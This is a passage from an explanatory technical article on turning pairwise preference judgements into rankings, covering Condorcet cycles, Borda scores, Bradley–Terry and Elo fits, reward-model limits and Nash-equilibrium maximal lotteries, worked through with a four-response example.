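# Aggregating pairwise preference judgements into rankings: Nash equilibrium, Borda and related rules

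## Pairwise judgements, the preference matrix and the four-response example

Pairwise preference aggregation turns many judgements of the form "this one is better than that one" into a ranking. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied it in the eighteenth century as a problem about elections, and statisticians and game theorists later added other methods. Developers of language models need it because much of what these models write can't be marked right or wrong. For example, a condolence letter has no correct answer, but a reader can usually say which of two letters is better. Developers use the resulting rankings to pick the best of several responses and to order models on public leaderboards. They can also use them to check a reward model, a trained network that gives a single response a numerical score meant to predict preference.

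Several rules can turn pairwise judgements into a ranking. Borda's rule ranks items by their average win rate. The Bradley–Terry model, from statistics, fits one strength number to each item. Another approach treats the judgements as payoffs in a game and looks for the game's Nash equilibrium. Voting theory has other rules, including Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny. These rules can produce different rankings from the same judgements. Ranking is harder when the majorities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which can happen even if no judge makes a mistake.

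### Where the judgements come from

In a pairwise judgement, a human or machine judge compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up for training data, in which an annotator sees two candidate responses to a prompt and indicates a preference. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split it into pairs, so four ranked responses become six pairs. Leaderboards collect votes from the public. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one of them or for a tie (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*).

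Language models now do much of the judging, in large part because they cost less than human annotators. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave a range of judge models 650 questions with six candidate answers each. Each question has 15 pairs of answers, and judging every pair twice takes 19,500 judgements. The researchers estimate that a cheap commercial model can make these in under an hour for less than $7, while human annotators would take about 100 days and cost about $82,000.

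They have each pair judged twice, once in each order, because language-model judges tend to favour an output based on its position in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen general-purpose judges they tested. Its two verdicts differed on 7% of pairs when six models of very different strength wrote the answers, and on 25% when a single model wrote all six. Human verdicts differed more often (14.5% and 33%), but different annotators saw the two orders, so part of the mismatch is disagreement between people.

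Some of it is also chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, a 2026 audit of models that judge edited images, separates the two effects by also repeating the question with the order unchanged. For the judge qwen3.5, where the gap was especially wide, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of verdicts and repeating the question reversed 10.5%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times about each of 29 pairs of good, closely matched responses, shuffling the order between trials. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for their pair, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. The study is small, its judges are old by now, and Yagubyan deliberately chose hard pairs, but the results are still a reason to be cautious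 about any table in which each cell rests on one call to a judge.

Evaluators differ in how they handle pairs where the two orders disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common remedy of recording a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a coin toss when a judge is picking the best of several candidate solutions. MT-Bench, an early benchmark for language-model judging, keeps a winner only when both orders agree, and some evaluators then drop the remaining pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports the order-sensitive pairs separately, on the ground that averaging would hide which comparisons the judge cannot resolve.

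These choices rarely change which model wins, but they do change the margin. Suppose a judge compares outputs from models i and j on 100 prompts, in both orders, and the two verdicts agree on 50 of them, 40 for i and 10 for j. If the other 50 count as ties, at half a win each, i's share is (40 + 25)/100 = 0.65. If they are dropped, it is 40/50 = 0.80. Deciding each of them by coin toss gives 0.65 on average, with some added noise. The difference affects only rules that use the size of the win, since rules that use only the winner treat 0.65 and 0.80 alike. Under any of these conventions, the 100 prompts supply 100 observations. Counting the two orders as independent would double the apparent sample, as *What Proves You Wrong* points out.

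Human voters often declare ties too. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in each of three Arena datasets were draws. The usual convention, which Halpern and colleagues give in a footnote, awards each side half a win. This treats the two outputs as equal, which Tang and colleagues doubt. When they left draws out of the rating updates, four rating systems predicted votes better by a relative 1–3%, even though the votes to predict still included draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 had labelled easiest and 35% more likely on those it had labelled most objective, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. So a tie often means that the prompt was too easy to distinguish the models. The gains in prediction are too small to justify discarding ties, but a table with many ties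 will probably understate the gap between two models on prompts hard enough to show one.

### The preference matrix

Call whatever is up for ranking an item. For two items i and j, let P(i,j) be the share of judgements that prefer i to j, with ties as half a win:

P(i,j) = (wins of i over j + ½ × ties) ÷ (comparisons of i with j)

The table of all these shares is the preference matrix. The two shares for a pair add up to 1, and an item against itself gets ½ by convention. The margin is M(i,j) = P(i,j) − P(j,i), which equals 2P(i,j) − 1 and runs from −1 to 1. Item i beats j, or has a majority over it, when P(i,j) is above ½, so the margin is positive. An item that beats every other item is a Condorcet winner. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) call this a strong Condorcet winner, and they call an item that wins or ties every pairing a weak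 one. Below, "Condorcet winner" means the strong kind.

A share of 0.60 can reflect disagreement between people or inconsistency in a single judge. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define P as the fraction of people who prefer one response to another, so 0.60 means that four people in ten disagree with the rest. If one language model answers the same question a hundred times, 0.60 measures how much its own judgements vary. The matrix entry is the same in both cases, so a rule that takes only the matrix as input gives the same result for both.

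The matrix also depends on whether the items are responses or models. When they are responses to one prompt, each prompt has its own matrix, so the 650 questions of Feng and colleagues give 650 matrices of six rows each. When they are whole models, there is one matrix, and each entry pools verdicts over many prompts and judges. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter with its own preferences among the competing systems, whereas *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pools individual votes. Its margin is wins minus losses, divided by wins plus losses, so ties are excluded. It sets the margin to zero for two models that were never compared, which makes them indistinguishable from two models with equal wins and losses.

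When judgements are pooled across prompts, the result depends on the mix of prompts. Khalaf and colleagues give a toy example with three models. On English prompts, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. On Spanish prompts, the only difference is that model 3 beats model 1, also by 0.6, which creates a cycle. In the pooled matrix, model 1's margin over model 3 is 0.6 × (English share − Spanish share). Model 1 is therefore the Condorcet winner if English prompts carry more than half the weight, and the cycle returns if they carry less, even though the models haven't changed.

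Public leaderboards also suffer from uneven coverage. Singh and colleagues found that in early 2025, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of a day's Arena battles, while the peak for the smaller developer Reka was 3.3%. Some entries of the matrix are therefore based on far more votes than others. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has since published its ranking code, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and includes a reweighting step for models with fewer battles.

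### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Condorcet's paradox needs only three judges and three items.

| Judge | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | Z, X, Y |

Judges 1 and 3 rank X above Y, judges 1 and 2 rank Y above Z, and judges 2 and 3 rank Z above X. Every majority is two to one, so P(X,Y) = P(Y,Z) = P(Z,X) = 2/3. The three items form a cycle even though each judge's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of judges makes up each majority. Only judge 1 belongs to both the majority for X over Y and the majority for Y over Z, and only judge 1 ranks X above Z.

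Cycles can be longer than three, but Liu and colleagues prove that any cycle contains a cycle of three as long as no pair is exactly tied, so checking triples is enough. A Condorcet winner can exist even when there is a cycle. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats each of them, with shares of 0.51 to 0.53. Unlike Condorcet's cycle, a cycle can also come from a single judge who is inconsistent from one pair to the next. Khalaf and colleagues cite several studies that found such circular preferences in comparisons of language models.

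### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a numerical score. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual way to train it, in which each example consists of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. If d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss for that example is log(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all examples, which tends to raise the scores of preferred responses and lower those of rejected ones. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which i beats j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the score of i minus the score of j. Developers then train the language model itself to produce responses that score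 highly.

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score, so it always sorts the responses into a ranking, perhaps with ties. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whatever the judges said about A and C. Liu and colleagues show that, when the judges are not evenly split on any pair, a set of scores that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Their proof allows any assignment of scores, so a larger network or more data cannot make the scores match majorities that contain a cycle.

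### Four responses

This example has four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with the following preference matrix. Each entry is the share of judgements in favour of the row response over the column response.

| P | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **C** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **D** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

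The margins follow by doubling each entry and subtracting 1.

| M | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| **B** | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **C** | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **D** | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is a cycle at the top and no Condorcet winner. D loses to all three, but it loses only narrowly to A, whereas it loses to B in 19 judgements out of 20.

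Nobody has to be confused for such numbers to arise. Twenty judges with these orders produce the matrix exactly:

| Number of judges | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, D, C |
| 7 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 1 | C, B, D, A |
| 1 | D, C, A, B |

For instance, twelve of the twenty (the first seven, the four and the last one) put A above B, and thirteen put C above A.

No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the matrix. In that model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Here those odds are 60 to 40 and 70 to 30, which would give A odds of 3.5 to 1 over C, a share of 0.78, but the actual share is 0.35.

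The four responses form six pairs, each with a majority preference. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities in the cycle, so it can agree with at most five of the six. Exactly three rankings agree with five, and all of them place D last. The order A, B, C, D contradicts the majority for C over A, the order B, C, A, D contradicts the majority for A over B, and the order C, A, B, D contradicts the majority for B over C. Aggregation rules differ in which of these they select, and some select a ranking that agrees with fewer than five. A reward model can also match at most five of the six majorities, or 83%, however much it is trained.

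Feng and colleagues use a similar count to grade judges. They find the smallest number of a judge's verdicts on one question that would have to change for all of them to fit a single order, ties allowed. They argue that this number is a lower bound on the judge's errors, because a fully correct set of verdicts would be consistent. The argument is sound for one judge and a question whose answers have a true order, but not for a pool of judges. The majorities of the twenty judges above would fit a consistent order if one were reversed, yet all twenty judges may have reported their own preferences accurately.

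## Borda scores and their link to the Bradley–Terry model

Borda's rule, published in 1784, uses complete rankings like those of the twenty judges. With n items, a judge's top choice gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. In the four-response example, seven judges put A first, four put it second, one put it third and eight put it last, so A's score is 7 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 30. B gets 41, C gets 31 and D gets 18, so the Borda ranking is B, C, A, D.

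### From rankings to pairwise wins

An item gets one point from a judge for each item that the judge ranks below it, so a judge who ranks A second of four responses gives it 2 points. An item's total points therefore equal its total pairwise wins. With m judges, item i's total is m times the sum of its shares P(i,j) over all other items j. For A, that is 20 × (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.55) = 30, as before.

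Dividing the total by m(n − 1), the most points an item could get, gives the Borda score, which is simply the item's average win rate against the other items:

Borda(i) = [sum of P(i,j) over all j other than i] ÷ (n − 1)

| Response | Shares against the others | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.95 = 2.05 | 0.683 |
| C | 0.65 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.55 | 0.517 |
| A | 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.55 = 1.50 | 0.500 |
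| D | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.300 |

This form needs only the preference matrix, so it works even if no judge saw all four responses. The scores always average ½, because the two shares for each pair add up to 1. Some papers count an item's comparison with itself, at ½, and divide by n. This moves every score towards ½ (B's becomes 0.638) without changing the order.

B comes first although a majority prefers A. Fifteen of the twenty judges put B first or second and only one put it last, whereas eight put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this result as typical of Borda, which favours responses that are acceptable to many people over responses with strong support in one particular contest. Critics usually complain that the rule can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

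### Which opponents count

An average win rate depends on the opponents. If D drops out of the example, B's score is (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55. A and C tie at 0.475, even though no one's opinion about A and C has changed. C leads A in the full example only because C beats D 60% of the time, while A beats D 55% of the time.

More generally, let w be the opponent distribution, where w(j) is the probability that the opponent is item j. The Borda score of item i under w is the sum of w(j) × P(i,j) over all items j, with P(i,i) = ½. The table gives the scores for three opponent distributions.

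| Opponents drawn (A / B / C / D) | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.513 | 0.350 | B, C, A, D |
| 40% / 50% / 5% / 5% | 0.545 | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.250 | A, B, C, D |
| 70% / 20% / 5% / 5% | 0.515 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.370 | C, A, B, D |

These are the only three rankings that agree with five of the six majorities. Borda's rule can produce any of them from the same matrix, depending on how often each response appears as an opponent.

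Few people choose this distribution deliberately. When a language model generates the candidate responses, the answers it writes most often are also the most common opponents, and near-copies of an answer add to that answer's weight. On a leaderboard, the opponents are whichever models are listed, weighted by how often the site shows them.

### How many comparisons a Borda score needs

Most datasets contain only some of the possible comparisons, so Borda scores usually have to be estimated. One method takes the share of comparisons an item won against each opponent and averages those shares. Another divides the item's total wins by its total comparisons. The two methods agree if the item met every opponent equally often. Otherwise, the second gives more weight to the opponents it met most often.

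For the average of shares, with N(i,j) independent judgements of items i and j, the standard error is

SE(i) = √[sum over j of P(i,j)(1 − P(i,j)) ÷ N(i,j)] ÷ (n − 1)

With 20 independent judgements per pair, the standard errors of the Borda scores are 0.063 for A, 0.053 for B and 0.061 for C. Each judgement between two items raises one score and lowers the other, so it counts twice in the gap between them. The gap between C and A is 0.017, and its standard error is 0.101, six times as large. It would take about 3,000 judgements per pair for this gap to equal two standard errors. The gap between B and C is ten times as large and needs only 26 judgements per pair.

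In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) prove a guarantee for ranking items by their number of wins. They call this method "Copeland counting", but it estimates Borda scores (with the item itself included at ½), whereas Copeland's rule counts majorities. If judges compare each pair of n items c times on average, and the k-th and (k+1)-th highest Borda scores differ by at least 8√(ln n ÷ (nc)), then the k items with the most wins are the true top k with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴. This holds for any preference matrix, including those with cycles. If the constant 8 is reduced to 1/7, every method has at least a one-in-seven chance of failing on some matrices.

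Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor is large. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the constant, so the two bounds on that number differ by a factor of about 3,000. For 100 models with a gap of 0.05 between the tenth and eleventh, a weaker version of the guarantee, with 4 in place of 8 and an error of at most 1 in 10,000, requires about 1.5 million comparisons. A standard-error calculation for those two models suggests that the gap would equal two standard errors with 40,000 comparisons spread evenly over all the models. The number needed in practice probably lies between 40,000 and 1.5 million.

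A full ranking takes many more comparisons than a top ten, because the condition has to hold for every pair of neighbours. Among n items the average gap between neighbours is at most 1/n, so the guarantee requires on the order of n³ ln n comparisons. This is a reason to distrust small differences in rank in the middle of a long leaderboard.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the error of the win fraction when the same person judges several pairs. Each of u users judges d pairs, and both items in a pair are drawn independently from one opponent distribution. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√u. Because one person's answers may all be correlated, more judgements per user help only up to a point, after which only adding users reduces the bound. The bound also gets worse if some item rarely appears. When items are drawn equally often, the number of comparisons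 it requires grows with the square of the number of items, which is more pessimistic than Shah and Wainwright's result for a fixed gap.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo

Under the Bradley–Terry model, item i beats item j with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i is item i's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If we write π_i for e^(s_i), this probability equals π_i/(π_i + π_j), so an item with twice another's strength π beats it with probability 2/3. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Ernst Zermelo used the model in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

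Statisticians fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed judgements most probable. The reward model's training loss, described above, is the negative logarithm of this likelihood.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess around 1960, use the same formula but update after each game. In the common version, a player's new rating is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

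After each game, Elo adds K × (result − expected result) to a player's rating. The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)). A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If K is 32, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points.

Each Elo update is a small step towards scores that make the latest result more likely. With a small K and many games in random order, ratings eventually fluctuate around the Bradley–Terry fit. But the order of the games affects Elo ratings. If two players start level, and one wins the first five games and the other wins the next five, the second player finishes with the higher rating, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit puts them level. Elo therefore suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, better than a fixed set of responses.

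### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

When every pair has the same number of comparisons and every item has its own Bradley–Terry score, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks the items in the same order as Borda, even if the model describes the judgements poorly.

1. Consider how the log-likelihood changes as s_i rises slightly. Each win of i over j contributes 1 − σ(s_i − s_j), and each loss contributes −σ(s_i − s_j). The total for opponent j is therefore i's wins over j minus N(i,j) × σ(s_i − s_j), which is observed wins minus predicted wins.

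2. At the maximum, a slight change in s_i makes no difference, so these terms add up to zero over all opponents. Each item's predicted number of wins equals its observed number.

3. If all pairs have the same number of judgements, that number cancels. The sum of i's observed shares P(i,j) then equals the sum of its predicted shares σ(s_i − s_j). The observed sum is n − 1 times the Borda score.

4. Add ½ to both sums, for the item against itself, which the model also puts at σ(0) = ½. The predicted sum now runs over all n items, so it is f(s_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − s_j) over every j. This function is the same for every item, and it rises with t. An item with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

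For the four responses, the fitted scores are 0.59 for B, 0.05 for C, 0.00 for A and −0.65 for D. The gap between B and D corresponds to about 215 Elo points. The fit reproduces each response's total but not the results of individual pairs.

| Pair | Observed share for the first | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.357 |
| A against C | 0.35 | 0.487 |
| A against D | 0.55 | 0.656 |
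| B against C | 0.70 | 0.631 |
| B against D | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| C against D | 0.60 | 0.668 |

A's observed and fitted shares both add up to 1.50, even though the fit clearly favours B over A and 60% of judgements preferred A. So the theorem supports only the order of the scores, not the accuracy of the predicted win rate for any particular pair.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation in the second step goes back to Zermelo, and several later authors rederived it assuming that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the general result in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to language model training. They point out that if developers optimise a language model freely against a Bradley–Terry reward, the best response is the one with the highest Borda score. Their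 main concern is that using a single score per response hides differences between judges.

The result also explains why Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data, sometimes failed in Shah and Wainwright's experiments. They simulated 500 items and tried to recover the top 125 using either this algorithm or win counts. In the five settings with enough comparisons, counting always succeeded. Spectral MLE succeeded when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one, but it often failed otherwise, for example when two groups of judges had opposite tastes. Because every pair had the same number of comparisons, an exact Bradley–Terry fit would have given the same order as the counts, so the failures must come from the algorithm's approximations and not from the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

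They also ran both methods on three sets of judgements by online workers, who compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. These questions have correct answers. Counting recovered the top quarter of the items more accurately and was about 100,000 times faster. The sets had only 8 to 16 items each, so the result is weak evidence about large leaderboards.

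### When some pairs have more comparisons than others

Equal counts are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Halpern and colleagues prove it for any opponent distribution, provided the two members of each pair are drawn from it independently. Some items may then appear more often than others, and the fitted order is the Borda order under that distribution. For example, if opponents are drawn as in the last row of the earlier table, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank the four responses C, A, B, D.

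The equality fails when how often judges compare two items depends on the pairing itself. Among just A, B and C from the example, judges might compare A with C only a fifth as often as the other pairs.

| Pair | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 100 | 70 to 30 |
| A against C | 20 | 7 to 13 |

The shares are the same as before, so the Borda scores are still 0.55 for B and 0.475 for A and C. With equal counts, the Bradley–Terry fit would also put B first and leave the other two tied. With these counts, the fitted scores are 0.28 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.42 for C. A moves from joint last to first because the one pair it loses now has few comparisons. As a check, the fit predicts 53.6 wins for A over B and 13.4 over C, which add up to the 67 that A actually won.

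It doesn't follow that a Borda score is the better summary whenever counts are uneven. Suppose models F, G and H produce these results:

| Pair | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F against G | 30 | 20 to 10 |
| G against H | 200 | 180 to 20 |
| F against H | 19 | 18 to 1 |

G won 190 of its 230 comparisons (83%) and F won 38 of 49 (78%), so the win fraction puts G first. But G mostly faced the weak model H. Strengths of 18, 9 and 1 for F, G and H reproduce all three pairwise results exactly, so the Bradley–Terry fit correctly puts F first. Averaging each model's win shares against the other two also puts F first (0.81 for F, 0.62 for G).

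This ability to correct for easy opponents is the main argument for using Bradley–Terry on leaderboards, where many pairs have few votes or none. The model makes the correction by comparing items indirectly, through their results against other items. If F is twice as strong as G and G is nine times as strong as H, the model implies that F is eighteen times as strong as H. This inference fails in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The first two results lead the model to predict that A beats C, and only direct comparisons of A and C can correct that prediction.

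An analyst can get the Borda order from a Bradley–Terry fit by weighting the judgements so that each pair counts equally. This adds noise, since a pair with 20 judgements then matters as much as one with 200. A pair with no judgements can't be weighted, so the analyst has to rely on the model for that pair.

Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the equivalence to pairs whose members are not drawn independently, and they note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that under some patterns of pairing, the top-ranked model's average value to users can be lower than another model's by an arbitrarily large factor. This worst-case result relies on artificial populations and pairings, so it does not estimate the error on the real leaderboard, but it shows that the pairing scheme can affect the ranking even with unlimited votes.

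### Other conditions

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes infinite data, but only to ensure that the observed Borda scores equal those of the whole population. The four-step proof works for any finite dataset with equal counts for every pair, where it links the fitted order to the observed scores. When pairs are sampled at random, a small dataset will have uneven counts by chance, and the fitted and observed orders may differ for items with similar scores.

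The likelihood must also have a maximum. If an item wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps increasing as the item's score rises, so no finite score maximises it. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty shrinks the scores towards zero but keeps their order, because it adds to f(t) a term that also rises with t and is the same for every item.

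The proof also depends on the logistic function. Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution instead. When its likelihood is maximized, the gap between observed and predicted wins gets a different weight for each pair. An item's total wins therefore need not equal its predicted total, and the proof no longer guarantees the Borda order.

Finally, the training data must preserve how the votes split. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several judgements per pair and keep only the majority verdict. In the example, 0.60 and 0.95 would both become 1. A, B and C would have two wins each and D none, so a Bradley–Terry fit would tie A, B and C. It would in effect follow Copeland's rule, which ranks items by the number of pairwise majorities they win.

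### Reward models that cannot score each response freely

The least realistic condition is that each response has its own independent score. A reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so changing the score of one response changes others. The shared parameters let the model score responses that were not in its training data, but the second step of the proof is no longer justified, because it changes one score while keeping the others fixed.

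Sometimes the theorem still describes a trained model well. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. An alternative numbered a is worth a to every judge if a is below 0.8. Otherwise, it is worth 2a to half of the judges and nothing to the rest. The average value therefore keeps rising with a, but the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold because half of the judges now prefer almost everything else. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, not the average value. However, this is an easy case for a flexible model because there is only one input and the pattern is simple.

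Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a more restricted model, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights, which corresponds to freezing a pretrained language model and training one new layer on top. Each judge also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes each judge as a direction in a fixed embedding (the space of features).

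They prove that Bradley–Terry training can then reverse a unanimous preference, giving a response a higher reward than one that every judge prefers to it. This can't happen when each response has its own free score, because the fitted scores follow the Borda order, and a response that every judge prefers to another has a higher Borda score.

For example, suppose four judges rank four responses. Three rank them N, M, K, L, using weights of 1 and 20 on the two features. The fourth ranks them K, L, N, M, using weights of −20 and −1. All four prefer K to L.

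| Response | Features | Borda score | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| L | 1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.047 |
| M | 11, 0 | 0.50 | 0.520 |
| N | 1, 10 | 0.83 | 1.834 |

The Bradley–Terry fit to all six pairs gives weights of about 0.047 and 0.179, which puts K last. K scores higher than L only if the second weight is more than ten times the first, and here it is less than four times. K and L have similar features, so moderate weights always predict a nearly even split between them (49% for K in this fit). Weights that put K clearly ahead would fit the pairs involving M and N worse, and those pairs affect the total loss more. The linear form can represent the unanimous preference, since each judge's own weights do so, and the fit misses it because it minimises the total loss.

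Other common training losses have the same problem. The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues restate it, covers a broad class of convex losses, including the hinge loss. Ge and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training fails even when the judges supply complete rankings, so more data would not help. They also show that it can fail to return an order that agrees with every majority, which is less surprising because Borda's rule can fail in the same way even with free scores.

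The practical importance of this is uncertain. The theorem shows that some set of features and judges produces a reversal, but not that reversals are common. Developers also often train the features along with the last layer, which gives the model more flexibility. But Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown the same failure in richer kinds of reward model, so extra flexibility doesn't necessarily prevent it. Reversals are also most likely between responses with similar features, such as K and L, and comparisons of a model's own samples contain many such pairs.

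Researchers have proposed several repairs. Ge and colleagues' rule fills the ranking from the top. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each place goes to the remaining response that wins the most majority comparisons, provided that some set of weights can produce the ranking so far and that no response is placed above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule satisfies unanimity and returns the majority order when there is one, but it needs far more complete information about each judge than developers usually collect. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also accepts partial rankings and cycles. On simulated and real preference data, it violated unanimity and majority consistency less often than linear Bradley–Terry, but did not eliminate the violations. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart's *The Representation-Rationalizability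 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy restore both properties by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

Dong and colleagues show what more detailed features can and can't fix with an example in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next with a share of 2/3. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the two must get equal rewards, and the model predicts ½ where the true share is 1/3. More detailed features remove that error, but the model must then fit the whole cycle, which no set of scores can do.

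They accordingly split the avoidable part of a reward model's loss into a part due to what the features leave out and a part that no single score could fit. As the features get finer, a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second rises. On three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model with finer features can always copy the rewards of a coarser one, so finer features can't make the best possible reward worse. The intermediate optimum must come from how the reward is trained or from limits placed on its scores.

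## The Nash equilibrium of a preference matrix

An item's Borda score depends on how often it is compared with each opponent, and in most datasets those frequencies depend on how the comparisons happened to be sampled. The Nash equilibrium is instead a distribution over items that is computed from the preference matrix itself. If opponents are drawn from this distribution, no item wins more than half of its comparisons on average.

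### The margin game

Suppose two players each name an item without seeing the other's choice. If the first player names i and the second names j, the first receives M(i,j) and the second receives M(j,i), which is the same amount with the opposite sign. In the four-response example, a player who names B receives 0.90 if the opponent names D and −0.20 if the opponent names A. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same choices and payoffs.

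A player who always names the same response is easy to beat, because every response here loses to at least one other. Players can do better by choosing at random according to a lottery, a probability distribution over the responses. If p(i) is the probability of naming i, the lottery's average payoff against an opponent who names j is the sum over i of p(i) × M(i,j).

Two lotteries form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could raise their own average payoff by switching to a different lottery while the other player's lottery stays the same. In this game, a lottery p can be part of an equilibrium exactly when

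sum over i of p(i) × M(i,j) ≥ 0 for every item j

The condition comes from the value of the game, which is zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. The first player has a lottery that earns at least the value on average against any strategy, and the second player has one that stops the first from earning more. If the value of the margin game were positive, the second player could guarantee the same amount by copying the first player's lottery, because the game is symmetric. Both players would then gain on average, which is impossible when their payoffs sum to zero. A negative value leads to the same contradiction with the roles reversed. So every preference matrix has a lottery that guarantees an average payoff of at least zero, and the inequality above expresses that guarantee.

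A lottery that satisfies the inequality is a maximal lottery, and the probability it gives to an item is that item's equilibrium weight. Against any fixed opponent, a response drawn from a maximal lottery wins an expected share of at least ½ of the judgements. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) therefore treats a maximal lottery as a randomised version of a Condorcet winner. The guarantee holds only on average over draws. In the example, whichever response is drawn, a majority prefers some other response.

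Some papers, such as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), use the shares P(i,j) as payoffs instead of the margins. This makes the value ½ but leaves the equilibria unchanged, because P(i,j) = ½ + M(i,j)/2.

Nobody plays this game when ranking responses, so it isn't obvious why its equilibrium should matter. The best direct argument is the guarantee the equilibrium provides. A theorem also singles out Nash equilibrium as the only solution concept with certain attractive properties across all games, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the same for voting. Preference matrices produce only symmetric zero-sum games, and a concept that is unique across all games need not be unique within that small class. Results that do single out maximal lotteries start from properties of voting rules, such as how a rule treats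 clones.

### One idea under several names

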